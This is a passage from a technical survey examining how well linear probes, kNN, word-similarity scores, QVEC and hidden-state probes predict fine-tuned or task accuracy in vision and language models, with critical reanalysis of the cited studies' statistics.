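In *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) ran a larger comparison with SimCLRv2, an improved version of SimCLR. They pretrained 13 ResNets with between 24 million and 795 million parameters, then fine-tuned each on 1%, 10% or all of ImageNet's labels. Linear evaluation always used all the labels and gave accuracies from 71.7% to 79.8%. The slopes and correlations below come from the published scores.

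| Labels used in fine-tuning | Fine-tuned accuracy (%) | Slope | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.9 to 74.9 | 2.08 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 68.4 to 80.1 | 1.42 | 0.997 |
| 100% | 76.3 to 83.1 | 0.82 | 0.990 |

A model one point ahead in linear evaluation is therefore about two points ahead after fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, but less than one point ahead after fine-tuning on all of them. The paper mentions a possible ceiling effect, in which improvements shrink as accuracy nears its limit. Fine-tuning can also do more to correct weak features when it has more labels.

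The comparison is imperfect because the models fine-tuned on 1% or 10% of the labels kept an extra layer from pretraining. But the original SimCLR models, which had no such layer, show the same pattern. From the narrowest ResNet-50 to the widest, linear accuracy rose by 6.8 points, while fine-tuned accuracy rose by 14.7 points with 1% of the labels, 8.7 with 10% and 4.4 with all of them.

Model size doesn't explain the correlation either. After controlling for the logarithm of the parameter count, the partial correlation between linear accuracy and fully fine-tuned accuracy is still about 0.95. For example, one ResNet-152 has slightly fewer parameters than one of the ResNet-50s (89 million against 94 million), but it scores 1.6 points higher in linear evaluation and 2.2 points higher after fine-tuning.

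But all 13 models are ResNets with the same kind of pretraining, so comparing them can't show whether linear evaluation favors some pretraining methods over others. The first SimCLR paper provides some evidence, comparing a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR to one pretrained on ImageNet labels across twelve other datasets. The label-trained model led by an average of 6.5 points in linear evaluation, but by only 0.6 after fine-tuning. Its lead on photographs of cars fell from 16.4 points to 0.8, and on aircraft it went from 10.7 points ahead to 2.1 behind.

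The cars dataset also shows that a forecast can be pointless when pretraining barely affects the final accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on it from random weights reached 91.4%, about the same as the two pretrained models (91.3% and 92.1%), so there was little difference for a probe to predict.

### Five ways of scoring 26 models

The most thorough test so far is by Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*. They took 26 self-supervised models, all pretrained on ImageNet, with either a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/16 (a mid-sized vision transformer) as the backbone. They scored each model on ImageNet in five ways:

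- linear evaluation
- k-nearest neighbours (kNN), which classifies an image by the labels of the training images with the most similar features
- fine-tuning on 100%, 10% or 1% of the labels

They then measured linear, kNN and fully fine-tuned accuracy on eleven other datasets and calculated Spearman correlations across the models. The other datasets included bird photographs, wildlife labelled by family, genus or species, and ImageNet categories drawn in different styles.

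Linear evaluation on ImageNet was the best overall predictor of results on the other datasets, with an average correlation of 0.85, followed closely by kNN at 0.84. With 26 models, a single correlation of 0.85 would have a 95% interval of about 0.69 to 0.93, so this difference is far too small to matter. Several of the models share a method or a backbone, which probably makes the true uncertainty larger.

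The figure of 0.85 only partly reflects fine-tuned accuracy, because it averages over three kinds of result on the other datasets, two of which (linear and kNN) are scores on frozen features. For fine-tuned accuracy alone, the best predictor was fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels.

Marks and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, they normalised the features before linear and kNN evaluation, which puts all features on a similar scale, but not before fine-tuning, so a test that fine-tunes on ImageNet treats the features the same way as the target does. Second, the other datasets are smaller than ImageNet, so the number of fine-tuning steps on them is closer to that of a run on 10% of the ImageNet labels than to that of a full run.

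Accuracy after full fine-tuning on ImageNet was a surprisingly weak predictor of fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets. The correlation was 0.73 for datasets with mostly new categories and 0.61 for datasets with familiar categories in new styles. Linear evaluation predicted better in both cases. Fine-tuned ImageNet scores fell in a narrow range, and some models with almost the same score had very different fine-tuned accuracy on other datasets.

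These correlations measure only how similarly the models rank. Accuracy on some datasets was much lower than on ImageNet even where the ranking was similar, so a team can't use linear evaluation to estimate how accurate a fine-tuned model will be on the team's own images. The study covers only classification, not tasks such as locating objects or estimating depth. Its result also differs from that of a 2020 paper by Newell and Deng, cited by Marks and colleagues, which found no correlation between linear and fine-tuned performance.

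### Masked-image models

Linear evaluation can badly underestimate the fine-tuned accuracy of masked-image models, which learn by filling in hidden patches of an image. In *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of ViT-Tiny, a 12-layer transformer with 5.7 million parameters. They pretrained each version on ImageNet for 400 epochs, one as a masked autoencoder (MAE) and the other with MoCo v3, a contrastive method.

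The third version, a distilled MAE, learned during pretraining to match the attention maps in its last layer (the weights that set how much each patch draws on the others) to those of a larger masked autoencoder. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset (training images) | Linear: MoCo v3 | Linear: MAE | Linear: distilled MAE | Fine-tuned: MoCo v3 | Fine-tuned: MAE | Fine-tuned: distilled MAE |
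|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (2,000) | 93.2 | 48.9 | 77.1 | 94.8 | 85.8 | 95.2 |
| Pets (4,000) | 83.5 | 25.0 | 55.5 | 87.8 | 76.5 | 89.1 |
| Aircraft (7,000) | 44.8 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 73.7 | 64.6 | 79.2 |
| Cars (8,000) | 44.5 | 8.8 | 16.4 | 83.9 | 78.8 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (50,000) | 73.4 | 31.0 | 58.4 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 85.0 |
| iNaturalist 2018 (438,000) | 36.2 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 54.5 | 60.6 | 63.6 |
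| ImageNet (1.28 million) | 62.1 | 23.3 | 42.0 | 76.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

On ImageNet, MoCo v3 is 38.8 points ahead of MAE in linear evaluation but 1.2 points behind after fine-tuning. On iNaturalist, a dataset of wildlife photographs, MoCo v3 also has a much higher probe score than MAE, whose probe accuracy is only 1.4%, but fine-tuned MAE beats fine-tuned MoCo v3 by 6.1 points. Fine-tuned MoCo v3 is also less accurate there than a ViT-Tiny trained from random weights, which reaches 58.7%.

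On the five smaller datasets, linear evaluation correctly ranks MoCo v3 above MAE. But it can also rank models wrongly on small datasets. On all seven datasets, the distilled MAE has lower linear accuracy than MoCo v3 but higher fine-tuned accuracy.

Details of the fine-tuning can matter as much as the choice of model. MoCo v3 reached 76.8% on ImageNet when the classifier used the average of all the patch features, and 73.7% with its usual set-up, in which the classifier uses a single summary vector called the class token.

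It isn't settled how much of the problem comes from masked pretraining. In the 2024 comparison, masked-image models also gained more from fine-tuning than their linear accuracy suggested, but they all used transformer backbones. DINO and MoCo v3, which don't rely on masking, were available with both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 backbones. Switching either method from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 moved it from below the overall trend to above it, where fine-tuned accuracy is higher than the trend predicts from linear accuracy. Marks and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the backbone.

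The backbone can't explain the ViT-Tiny results, since all three models use the same one. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, accuracy was 54.7 points higher than in linear evaluation for MAE, but only 14.7 points higher for MoCo v3. Model size may explain some of the disagreement between the studies, because Wang and colleagues found that a larger masked autoencoder had better features in its later layers. Normalisation may also matter, because it greatly improved the linear accuracy of some models in the 2024 study, especially masked-image models.

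### What the probe misses

A linear probe uses only the last layer's features, while fine-tuning starts from the weights of every layer. Wang and colleagues compared each model's features, layer by layer, with those of a ViT-Tiny trained on ImageNet labels. MAE's features resembled the label-trained model's in the early layers but not in the later ones. MoCo v3's features resembled the label-trained model's at almost every layer, which fits its much better probe scores.

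They then tested which layers matter for fine-tuning by keeping only the first few pretrained layers and resetting the rest to random weights. On ImageNet, the early layers provided most of the benefit of pretraining. With over a million labelled images, fine-tuning can apparently learn good later layers from random weights. On small datasets, accuracy kept rising as the researchers kept more pretrained layers, and the later layers mattered most where there were fewest images. MAE and MoCo v3 did about equally well on these small datasets with only the early layers kept, but MoCo v3 did better once the later ones were included.

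This may also help explain the results across the 26 models. If later layers matter most on small datasets, linear evaluation, which measures the last layer, could predict fine-tuned accuracy on those datasets better than a full run on ImageNet does. Fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels also depends on the early layers, which might be another reason it predicts best. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

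The distilled model provides a partial test, because distillation mainly changed the later layers. Distillation raised both linear and fine-tuned accuracy on all seven datasets, and improving the last layer helped particularly when there was little data. But the linear gain was a poor predictor of the fine-tuned gain. On ImageNet, linear accuracy rose by 18.7 points and fine-tuned accuracy by 0.4, while on aircraft they rose by 7.3 and 14.6.

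The probe can also use only linear structure. If a curved boundary separates two classes perfectly, a linear classifier can still have poor accuracy, but fine-tuning can reshape the features until a straight boundary works. Kaiming He and colleagues, who introduced masked autoencoders, suggested that the features these models learn are strong but non-linear.

Recent evidence for this is weak. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) tested frozen features on a very small image-classification dataset. The MAE features gave no significant result with linear probes, but reached an AUROC of 0.713 with XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees. That was better than a label-trained transformer, which had performed best with linear probes. But XGBoost also scored 0.689 on random vectors unrelated to the images, so the MAE result could easily be mostly noise.

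### Attention-based probes

Even within the last layer, a linear probe may miss information because it needs one vector for the whole image, usually the class token or the average of all the patch features. Contrastive training works on whole-image vectors, so it encourages the model to collect information in them, while masked-image training works on patches and leaves the information spread among them. If a bird covers 20 of an image's 196 patches, averaging gives about 90% of the weight to the background.

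An attention-based probe learns which patches to use. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many designs and proposes a simpler one called efficient probing. Let $X$ be a matrix with one column of features for each patch. The probe learns several query vectors $u_j$, and for each it calculates

$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}(X^\top u_j), \qquad y_j = W_j X a_j$$

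The first step gives each patch a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The second step multiplies the weighted average of the patches by a learned matrix $W_j$ to produce $y_j$. The probe then joins the vectors $y_j$ and passes them to a linear classifier. With 768 features per patch and eight queries, computing the weights takes 6,144 parameters, compared with about 590,000 in a standard attention design. Both designs also need the matrices $W_j$.

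The paper reports that efficient probing consistently beat linear probing across several datasets and kinds of pretraining. For some models, an attention-based probe is the only sensible choice. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) used one because its model doesn't learn a single vector for the whole image.

An attention-based probe improves the forecast only if it ranks models closer to their order after fine-tuning. Raising every model's score by ten points would leave the ranking unchanged. The probe may improve the ranking of masked-image models whose patches contain good information, but it still reads only the last layer, so it would probably still underrate a model like MAE-Tiny, whose strength is in its early layers. It also has more parameters than a linear probe, so more of its accuracy may come from what the probe itself learns, which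 is the concern behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

Removing non-semantic information from the features seems to help linear evaluation even less. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) removed patch-position information from the features of masked-image models, and linear accuracy hardly changed, presumably because a trained classifier can already learn to ignore such information.

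Forecasting fine-tuned accuracy may become less important if fewer people fine-tune. *Attention, Please!* describes full fine-tuning as increasingly impractical for large models. If a team plans to freeze the backbone and train only a small classifier, as Mirhaji and colleagues meant to do with their bee photographs, that classifier's accuracy is the task performance they want to know. That accuracy still applies only to the task the classifier learned, as the FCMAE-only backbone's low concept accuracy showed.

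### Evidence from current models

Evidence for current vision models is limited. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the 26-model comparison with newer models, or to test whether attention-based probes predict fine-tuned accuracy better than linear ones. A simple test of the second question would be to score the same models with both kinds of probe, fine-tune them all, and compare how strongly each set of scores correlates with fine-tuned accuracy.

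Researchers still rank models by linear evaluation. *IFC-SSL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for microscope images of cells, uses it to compare 48 combinations of pretraining method, backbone and starting weights.

Two recent studies found that linear evaluation poorly predicted how well a vision model performed in other uses. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) connected different vision backbones to a language model and tested the combined systems on answering questions about images and locating objects. Linear accuracy only partly explained the results. ViT-B had higher linear accuracy than the smaller ViT-S but did worse overall, and three larger versions of another backbone, MaxViT, did worse than the smallest version despite much higher linear accuracy.

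*What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) studied image generators trained to match the features of a pretrained vision model. Measures of how well those features preserve an image's spatial layout predicted the quality of the generated images much better than linear accuracy did. The result was similar when fully fine-tuned accuracy replaced linear accuracy, so even a perfect forecast of fine-tuned accuracy would have been a poor way to choose the pretrained model here.

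## Word-similarity scores and linguistic probes as forecasts of language task results

Language researchers first tested this kind of forecast at length on word embeddings, which give a word like "bank" the same vector in every sentence, unlike a language model's hidden states, which change with context. Language systems of the 2010s took word embeddings as input, so their builders had to choose an embedding, and retraining a whole system with every candidate was slow.

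Researchers scored word vectors on their own, which is called intrinsic evaluation, and hoped the ranking would hold in extrinsic evaluation, where the vectors are part of a working system. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) notes that researchers often use intrinsic evaluation to approximate extrinsic evaluation, although many common intrinsic scores for word vectors might not correlate with extrinsic ones.

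### Word similarity and other intrinsic scores

The usual intrinsic test of word vectors was word similarity. People rate how similar the words in each pair are, researchers calculate the cosine similarity of the words' vectors, and the score is the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosine similarities. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) acknowledged that the test is fast and takes little computation but concluded that the field couldn't keep relying on it. One problem is that the ratings often reflect association rather than similarity. "Coffee" and "cup" get high ratings in some datasets, though a cup isn't much like coffee.

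In *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2016), Ammar, Mulcaire and colleagues compared four intrinsic scores with results on two tasks. They trained 17 embeddings, each covering English, Italian and Danish. One task was sorting news articles by topic. The other was dependency parsing, which means finding the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on.

| Pearson correlation with | Article sorting | Parsing |
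|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Word translation | 0.07 | -0.29 |
| multiQVEC | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| multiQVEC-CCA | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The two established scores, word similarity and word translation, predicted task results poorly. The other two scores are versions of QVEC, explained below. But with 17 embeddings, any correlation between about -0.48 and 0.48 has a 95% interval that includes zero. Every correlation in the parsing column falls in that range, so the experiment can't show which score best predicts parsing results, or whether any of them is useful for it. Twelve of the embeddings also came from the same training method, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

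Blair, Merhav and Barry (2016), in *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations*, used a different intrinsic test, which measures how well the vectors can be used to find the odd one out in a group. For example, iPhoto is the odd one out in a group with iOS, Android, Firefox OS and Windows Phone, which are mobile operating systems. Scores on this test correlated above 0.97 with accuracy on sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), but had little or no correlation with accuracy on chunking (finding noun phrases such as "the old bridge").

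Blair and colleagues expected this difference because their groups differ in meaning and not in grammar. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't fit all their results. On a standard word-analogy test, their scores correlated more strongly with the grammatical questions than with those about meaning. The content of an intrinsic test therefore doesn't reliably indicate which tasks it will predict.

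Missing words can also distort the ranking, since intrinsic tests usually skip any word that an embedding doesn't cover. In a larger comparison by Ammar and colleagues, one embedding scored 51.0 on English word similarity but covered only 23% of the test, while another scored 43.0 and covered 71%. The second scored higher on the words that all the embeddings covered. Task scores don't have this problem because a working system has to handle every word in its input.

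Results for word vectors remained mixed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared six embedding models in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* and again found that some intrinsic scores tracked performance on language tasks better than others.

### QVEC, a score designed to correlate with tasks

QVEC compares an embedding with a table of word properties compiled by linguists. *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations* (Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer, 2016) describes the measure and proposes an improved version. For tasks that depend on meaning, the table covers 4,199 nouns and verbs across 41 broad categories. Each entry is the share of a word's uses that fall in a category. For example, "duck" gets 0.31 for animals and 0.69 for motion.

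Let $x_i$ be the values of the embedding's dimension $i$ across all the words, and $s_j$ the values of property $j$. QVEC matches each dimension to at most one property and adds up the correlations of the matched pairs:

$$\mathrm{QVEC} = \max_{a}\ \sum_i \sum_j a_{ij}\, r(x_i, s_j), \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} \le 1$$

where $a_{ij}$ is 1 if dimension $i$ is matched to property $j$ and 0 otherwise.

This sum tends to grow with the number of dimensions, so scores for embeddings of different sizes aren't comparable. It also depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance, and each matches one property perfectly, giving a QVEC of 2. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees lowers each dimension's highest correlation to about 0.71 and QVEC to 1.41, although a linear classifier would do equally well with either version.

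The improved version, QVEC-CCA, replaces the matching with canonical correlation analysis. It looks for one weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions and one weighted sum of the properties that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\mathrm{QVEC\text{-}CCA} = \max_{v,\,w}\ r(X^\top v,\ S^\top w)$$

Each column of $X$ holds a word's vector, and the matching column of $S$ holds its properties. The weights $v$ amount to a linear probe, except that the probe's target is also fitted, through $w$. Tsvetkov and colleagues correlated intrinsic scores with task results across 21 embeddings. The first three rows are for word-similarity datasets.

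| Pearson correlation with | Newsgroup topics | Metaphor | Sentiment | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.46 | -0.38 | 0.68 |
| MEN | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.55 | -0.32 | 0.51 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.20 | -0.21 |
| QVEC | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| QVEC-CCA | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

QVEC-CCA is clearly useful for sentiment, where the 95% interval for its correlation is 0.83 to 0.97. It is practically tied with MEN for newsgroup topics, and WordSim-353 has a higher correlation with parsing. For tagging and parsing, the researchers replaced the categories of meaning with part-of-speech tags. Using both the categories and the tags raised QVEC-CCA's correlation with parsing from 0.50 to 0.63 but left its correlation with tagging at 0.23. The increase for parsing makes sense if parsing also depends on meaning,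 though 21 embeddings are too few to be sure of a difference that small.

### Predicting fine-tuned accuracy from three probes

After language models such as BERT replaced fixed word vectors, fine-tuned accuracy became the usual result to predict. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) tested whether linguistic probes could predict it. Fine-tuning one model on the paper's six tasks took around 30 hours on a GPU, while probing took about 40 minutes on a GPU to store the hidden states, then 80 minutes on a CPU.

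The study started with five 12-layer models: RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. To get more variety, it added damaged versions of the first four, made by training them further on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 steps. This gave 25 models in total.

The probes covered seven properties of a sentence:

- the tense of the main verb
- whether the subject is singular or plural
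- whether the object is singular or plural
- the depth of the grammatical tree
- whether two neighbouring words have changed places
- whether two joined clauses have changed places
- whether another word has replaced one of the originals

Probing seven properties at 12 layers gives 84 accuracies for each model. Zhu and colleagues then used linear regression to predict fine-tuned accuracy from three of them,

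$$\hat{A} = \theta_0 + \theta_1 s_1 + \theta_2 s_2 + \theta_3 s_3$$

where $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the chosen probe accuracies. They tried every possible set of three and reported the best one for each task. For comparison, they ran the same regression on random numbers. The table gives both errors in percentage points of accuracy, with the random-number errors calculated from the published reductions.

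| Task | Error with random numbers | Error with three probes | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 5.7 | 3.3 | 42 |
| CoLA (is the sentence acceptable English?) | 2.2 | 0.5 | 76 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 2.8 | 1.5 | 48 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 73 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer the question?) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 81 |
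| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 5.4 | 1.3 | 77 |

These reductions are the basis for the paper's claim that three probes cut the error by 40% to 80%. On SST-2 and QNLI, even random numbers gave an error of only about one point, because the 25 models' accuracies were so similar.

The regression can give a probe a negative weight, so a good fit doesn't mean that higher probe accuracy goes with better task performance. The layers where probes were most accurate weren't necessarily the most useful for predicting task performance. For example, the tree-depth probe at layer 1 explained a significant share of the variation on all six tasks, although the first layer of such a model usually holds mostly surface information.

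### A weak baseline and a long search

Random numbers contain no information about a model, so they are a weak baseline to beat. A more useful baseline would have been something already known about each model, such as which of the five original models it came from or how long it was trained on scrambled text.

The search also favoured the probes. Zhu and colleagues reported the best of the 95,284 possible combinations of three accuracies from 84, but they don't describe a similar search for the random numbers. With 25 models, the best match among 84 columns of random numbers would typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with the models' task scores by chance.

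The choice of probes was unstable too. When the researchers repeated the search with probes trained on 400 examples per class instead of 1,200, only 2 of the 18 selected probes stayed the same, but the average reduction barely changed, from 66% to 68%. Many sets of three apparently fit about equally well, so the best-fitting set doesn't show which linguistic abilities a task needs.

The errors also may not really be prediction errors. The paper says that they come from five-fold cross-validation, in which the regression predicts models left out of the fitting. If so, twelve random numbers should give much larger errors than three, because a regression with more inputs has more ways to fit noise. But the published figures imply that the average error on every task was between 8% and 30% lower with twelve random numbers than with three.

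This happens when researchers measure a regression's error on the same models they fitted it to. The baseline error also varies between random draws, by about 5% with three numbers and 15% with twelve, which fits that explanation. If the explanation is correct, the study shows that three probe accuracies can closely describe 25 known results, which is a much weaker claim than that they can predict the result for a new model.

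### Did the corrupted models make prediction easier?

The best results don't seem to arise simply because further training on scrambled text damaged some models more than others. Such damage could lower both probe accuracy and fine-tuned accuracy, which would make the two correlate. But it lowered fine-tuned accuracy most on RTE and MRPC, the two tasks on which the probes reduced the error least.

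A more serious problem is that some of the models are variants of one another. On QQP, RoBERTa and its damaged versions all scored above 90%, while most of the other models scored around 80%. A regression could predict QQP scores well just by using probe accuracies to separate the RoBERTa versions from the other models, and cross-validation wouldn't prevent this unless it held out whole model families.

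Zhu and colleagues tested for this by trying to identify a model's family from three probe accuracies. The best set of three was right only 8% of the time, and they concluded that the damaged versions were sufficiently distinct. But random guessing among five families would be right about 20% of the time, so 8% suggests a problem with the test. One possible cause is that the split held out most of a family at once, leaving almost no examples of it to learn from.

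Holding out each family in turn would be a better test, but five originals are still too few for a precise answer.

### Probes for properties the task doesn't need

Zhu and colleagues included tense, subject number and object number among their probes. Ravichander and colleagues had studied the same three properties two years earlier, but asked whether a model needs a property that a probe can detect. They trained small sentence encoders on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

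They then trained other encoders on a version of the task in which the property never varied. For tense, they kept only pairs in which both sentences had a past-tense main verb, so tense couldn't help find the answer. They trained the comparison encoders on the same amount of ordinary data. Probes were about equally accurate on both sets of encoders, as these results for one of the encoders show (chance is 50%).

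| Probe accuracy (%) | Ordinary data | Property never varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Tense, random starting vectors | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number, random starting vectors | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number, random starting vectors | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The encoders in the first three rows started with pretrained word vectors, which contain a lot of information about tense and number. Probe accuracy fell considerably when the encoders started with random vectors instead, so much of the information the probes detected came from the word vectors and not from the inference task. But accuracy stayed above chance, and whether the property varied still had almost no effect on it.

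The researchers' automatic labels agreed with those of the standard probing dataset only 88% to 89% of the time, so their filtering probably left in some sentences with the other tense or number. Their synthetic experiment avoids this problem. They generated strings of the letters a and b and trained an encoder to decide whether two strings start with the same letter. They then inserted the letter c after the first position according to one of four rules, and trained a probe to detect whether a string contained a c.

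| Dataset | Where c appears | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | in a random half of the strings | nothing about the task |
| Uncorrelated | in first strings that start with a | how the first string starts, but not the answer |
| Partial | in any string that starts with a | part of what the task needs |
| Full | in both strings whenever they match | the answer |

The probe detected c well above chance in all four cases, even when c was pure noise. Smaller encoders did the task about as well as larger ones, but the probe was less accurate on them, so its accuracy would not have helped in choosing between encoders of different sizes. The encoders were small recurrent networks, and the researchers left transformers to future work.

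### Why both results can hold

Zhu and colleagues compared many models, while Ravichander and colleagues asked what a single model needs for its task. A probe can be useful for comparing models but useless for finding what one model needs if something else improves both probe and task scores. For example, better pretraining could make tense easier to detect and the model easier to fine-tune, even if the fine-tuned model never uses tense.

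In one encoder, replacing random starting word vectors with pretrained ones raised accuracy on the inference task from 63.3% to 70.1% and on the tense probe from 61.4% to 82.5%. Across the eight encoders compared, the correlation between the two accuracies, calculated from the published scores, is 0.67. Tense-probe accuracy would therefore be a fair guide for choosing among these encoders, even though it hardly changes when the variation in tense is removed from the training data.

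Such a forecast works only when the models differ mainly in the shared cause. The correlation would disappear among models with equally good pretraining that differ mainly in hidden state size, as it did in the synthetic experiment.

### Tests on more recent language models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with 32 models, including GPT-2, RoBERTa and Llama 3.1 8B. The task to be predicted was BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. This requires no fine-tuning, so the task uses the same weights as the probes.

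Their main probe tries to recover the grammatical tree of a sentence. It learns a matrix $B$ for which

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states of two words and $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between them in the tree. The probe's score is the share of the tree's links that these distances recover. Agarwal and colleagues also used two other syntactic probes and a control probe, which learned word-similarity information that has nothing to do with sentence structure.

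None of the three syntactic probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. The paper concludes that probing doesn't predict the outcome at all, but the data don't support a claim that strong. For the main probe, the published fit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from -0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate correlation is still possible. For the probe that identifies which word each word depends on, the correlation was practically zero.

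Agarwal and colleagues also tested 13 types of grammatical rule separately. Two of the probes significantly predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement, such as choosing "herself" rather than "himself" to refer to a girl. They doubt this result because the control probe, which contains no syntax, also predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. With so many combinations of probe and rule, a few strong correlations could easily occur by chance. But adding the control probe to the regression hardly changed the result for anaphor agreement, so it remains a possible exception.

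The probes were little better at predicting results on individual sentences. For four difficult sets of pairs, the researchers checked whether the main probe recovered the link that the grammatical choice depends on, such as the link from a verb to its subject. On three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models, about what chance would give if each were right about half the time.

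One possible reason is that different things make the probe and the task difficult. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that syntactic probes make more errors when related words are far apart or deeply nested, but that the predictability of the words hardly matters. BLiMP, however, compares word probabilities. A tree score also counts every link in the sentence, while a BLiMP pair may depend on only one.

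A probe trained to detect grammaticality itself should be closer to what the task measures. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) built one for each of 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They used the difference between the average final hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as the probe's direction. The training sentences came from linguistics papers and a textbook, and the test sentences from BLiMP.

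The probe worked on some of BLiMP's 67 datasets for every model, from 13% of them for the smallest to 94% for the largest Qwen3 model. To check whether it was simply detecting probable sentences, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points.

They then compared the probe with the models' own probabilities by counting how often each favoured the grammatical sentence in a pair. The probe was up to 13.4 points less accurate than the probabilities in small models, but up to 6.9 points more accurate in some large ones. The probe's accuracy relative to the probabilities rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of size. A forecast fitted to small models, where task accuracy is well above probe accuracy, would therefore overestimate the task accuracy of large models.

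The gap also depended on the grammatical rule. On some datasets the probe did better in nearly all models, and on others the probabilities did. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) found a similar split between two kinds of analogy when it compared probes with prompted answers. Averaging over a whole benchmark can therefore hide cases where a probe is a poor substitute for the task.

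## Hidden-state probes and the accuracy of language and vision-language models

Researchers can train a probe on a model's own record of right and wrong answers instead of on a property that the task needs. Three studies from 2026 probed current models and reached different conclusions. In the first, a probe predicts fairly well which questions a language model will get right. In the second, probe scores on 25 tasks have no clear relation to the models' accuracy on those tasks. In the third, some models answer no better than chance even though a linear probe can recover the answer from their hidden states almost perfectly. The conclusions differ mostly because each study trained its probes to predict something different.

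### Predicting which questions a model will get right

Teams usually test a checkpoint by having it generate answers to benchmark questions, which is slow when the answers are long. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* proposes a probe that estimates the probability of a correct answer from only the hidden states the checkpoint computes for the question, so the checkpoint doesn't have to generate anything.

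The researchers had the checkpoint answer each training question eight times and labeled the question with the share of correct answers, so a question it got right six times has a label of 0.75. They then trained the probe to predict these labels by minimizing squared error.

This probe is much more complex than a linear one. It is a small transformer that runs alongside the model and takes in the model's hidden states at every layer:

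$$Z^{(k)} = \mathrm{Decoder}^{(k)}\big(Z^{(k-1)} + W^{(k)}H^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $H^{(k)}$ holds the model's hidden states at layer $k$, $W^{(k)}$ is a learned matrix that converts them to the probe's width, and $Z^{(k)}$ holds the probe's states. A sigmoid turns the probe's final state for the last token into a probability.

The main experiments used checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. The table gives AUROC for the checkpoint at 800,000 training steps. A question counts as correct if at least half of the checkpoint's answers to it were right.

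| Benchmark | Training questions | Test questions | Transformer probe | Linear probe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 10,000 | 14,000 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7,500 | 1,300 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 6,000 | 500 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 5,200 | 1,400 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 100 | 64 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
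| MBPP (programming) | 710 | 250 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The transformer probe did best on every benchmark, although HumanEval's 64 test questions are too few to give a precise figure. The researchers attribute the weak MMLU result to a shortage of training questions. That seems doubtful, since MMLU had the most training questions of the six benchmarks.

They also conclude from the linear probe's poor results that the relation between hidden states and success is highly non-linear. But their linear baseline fits a separate regression at each layer and averages the predictions, so uninformative layers count as much as the best one. A linear probe on a well-chosen layer might have done considerably better.

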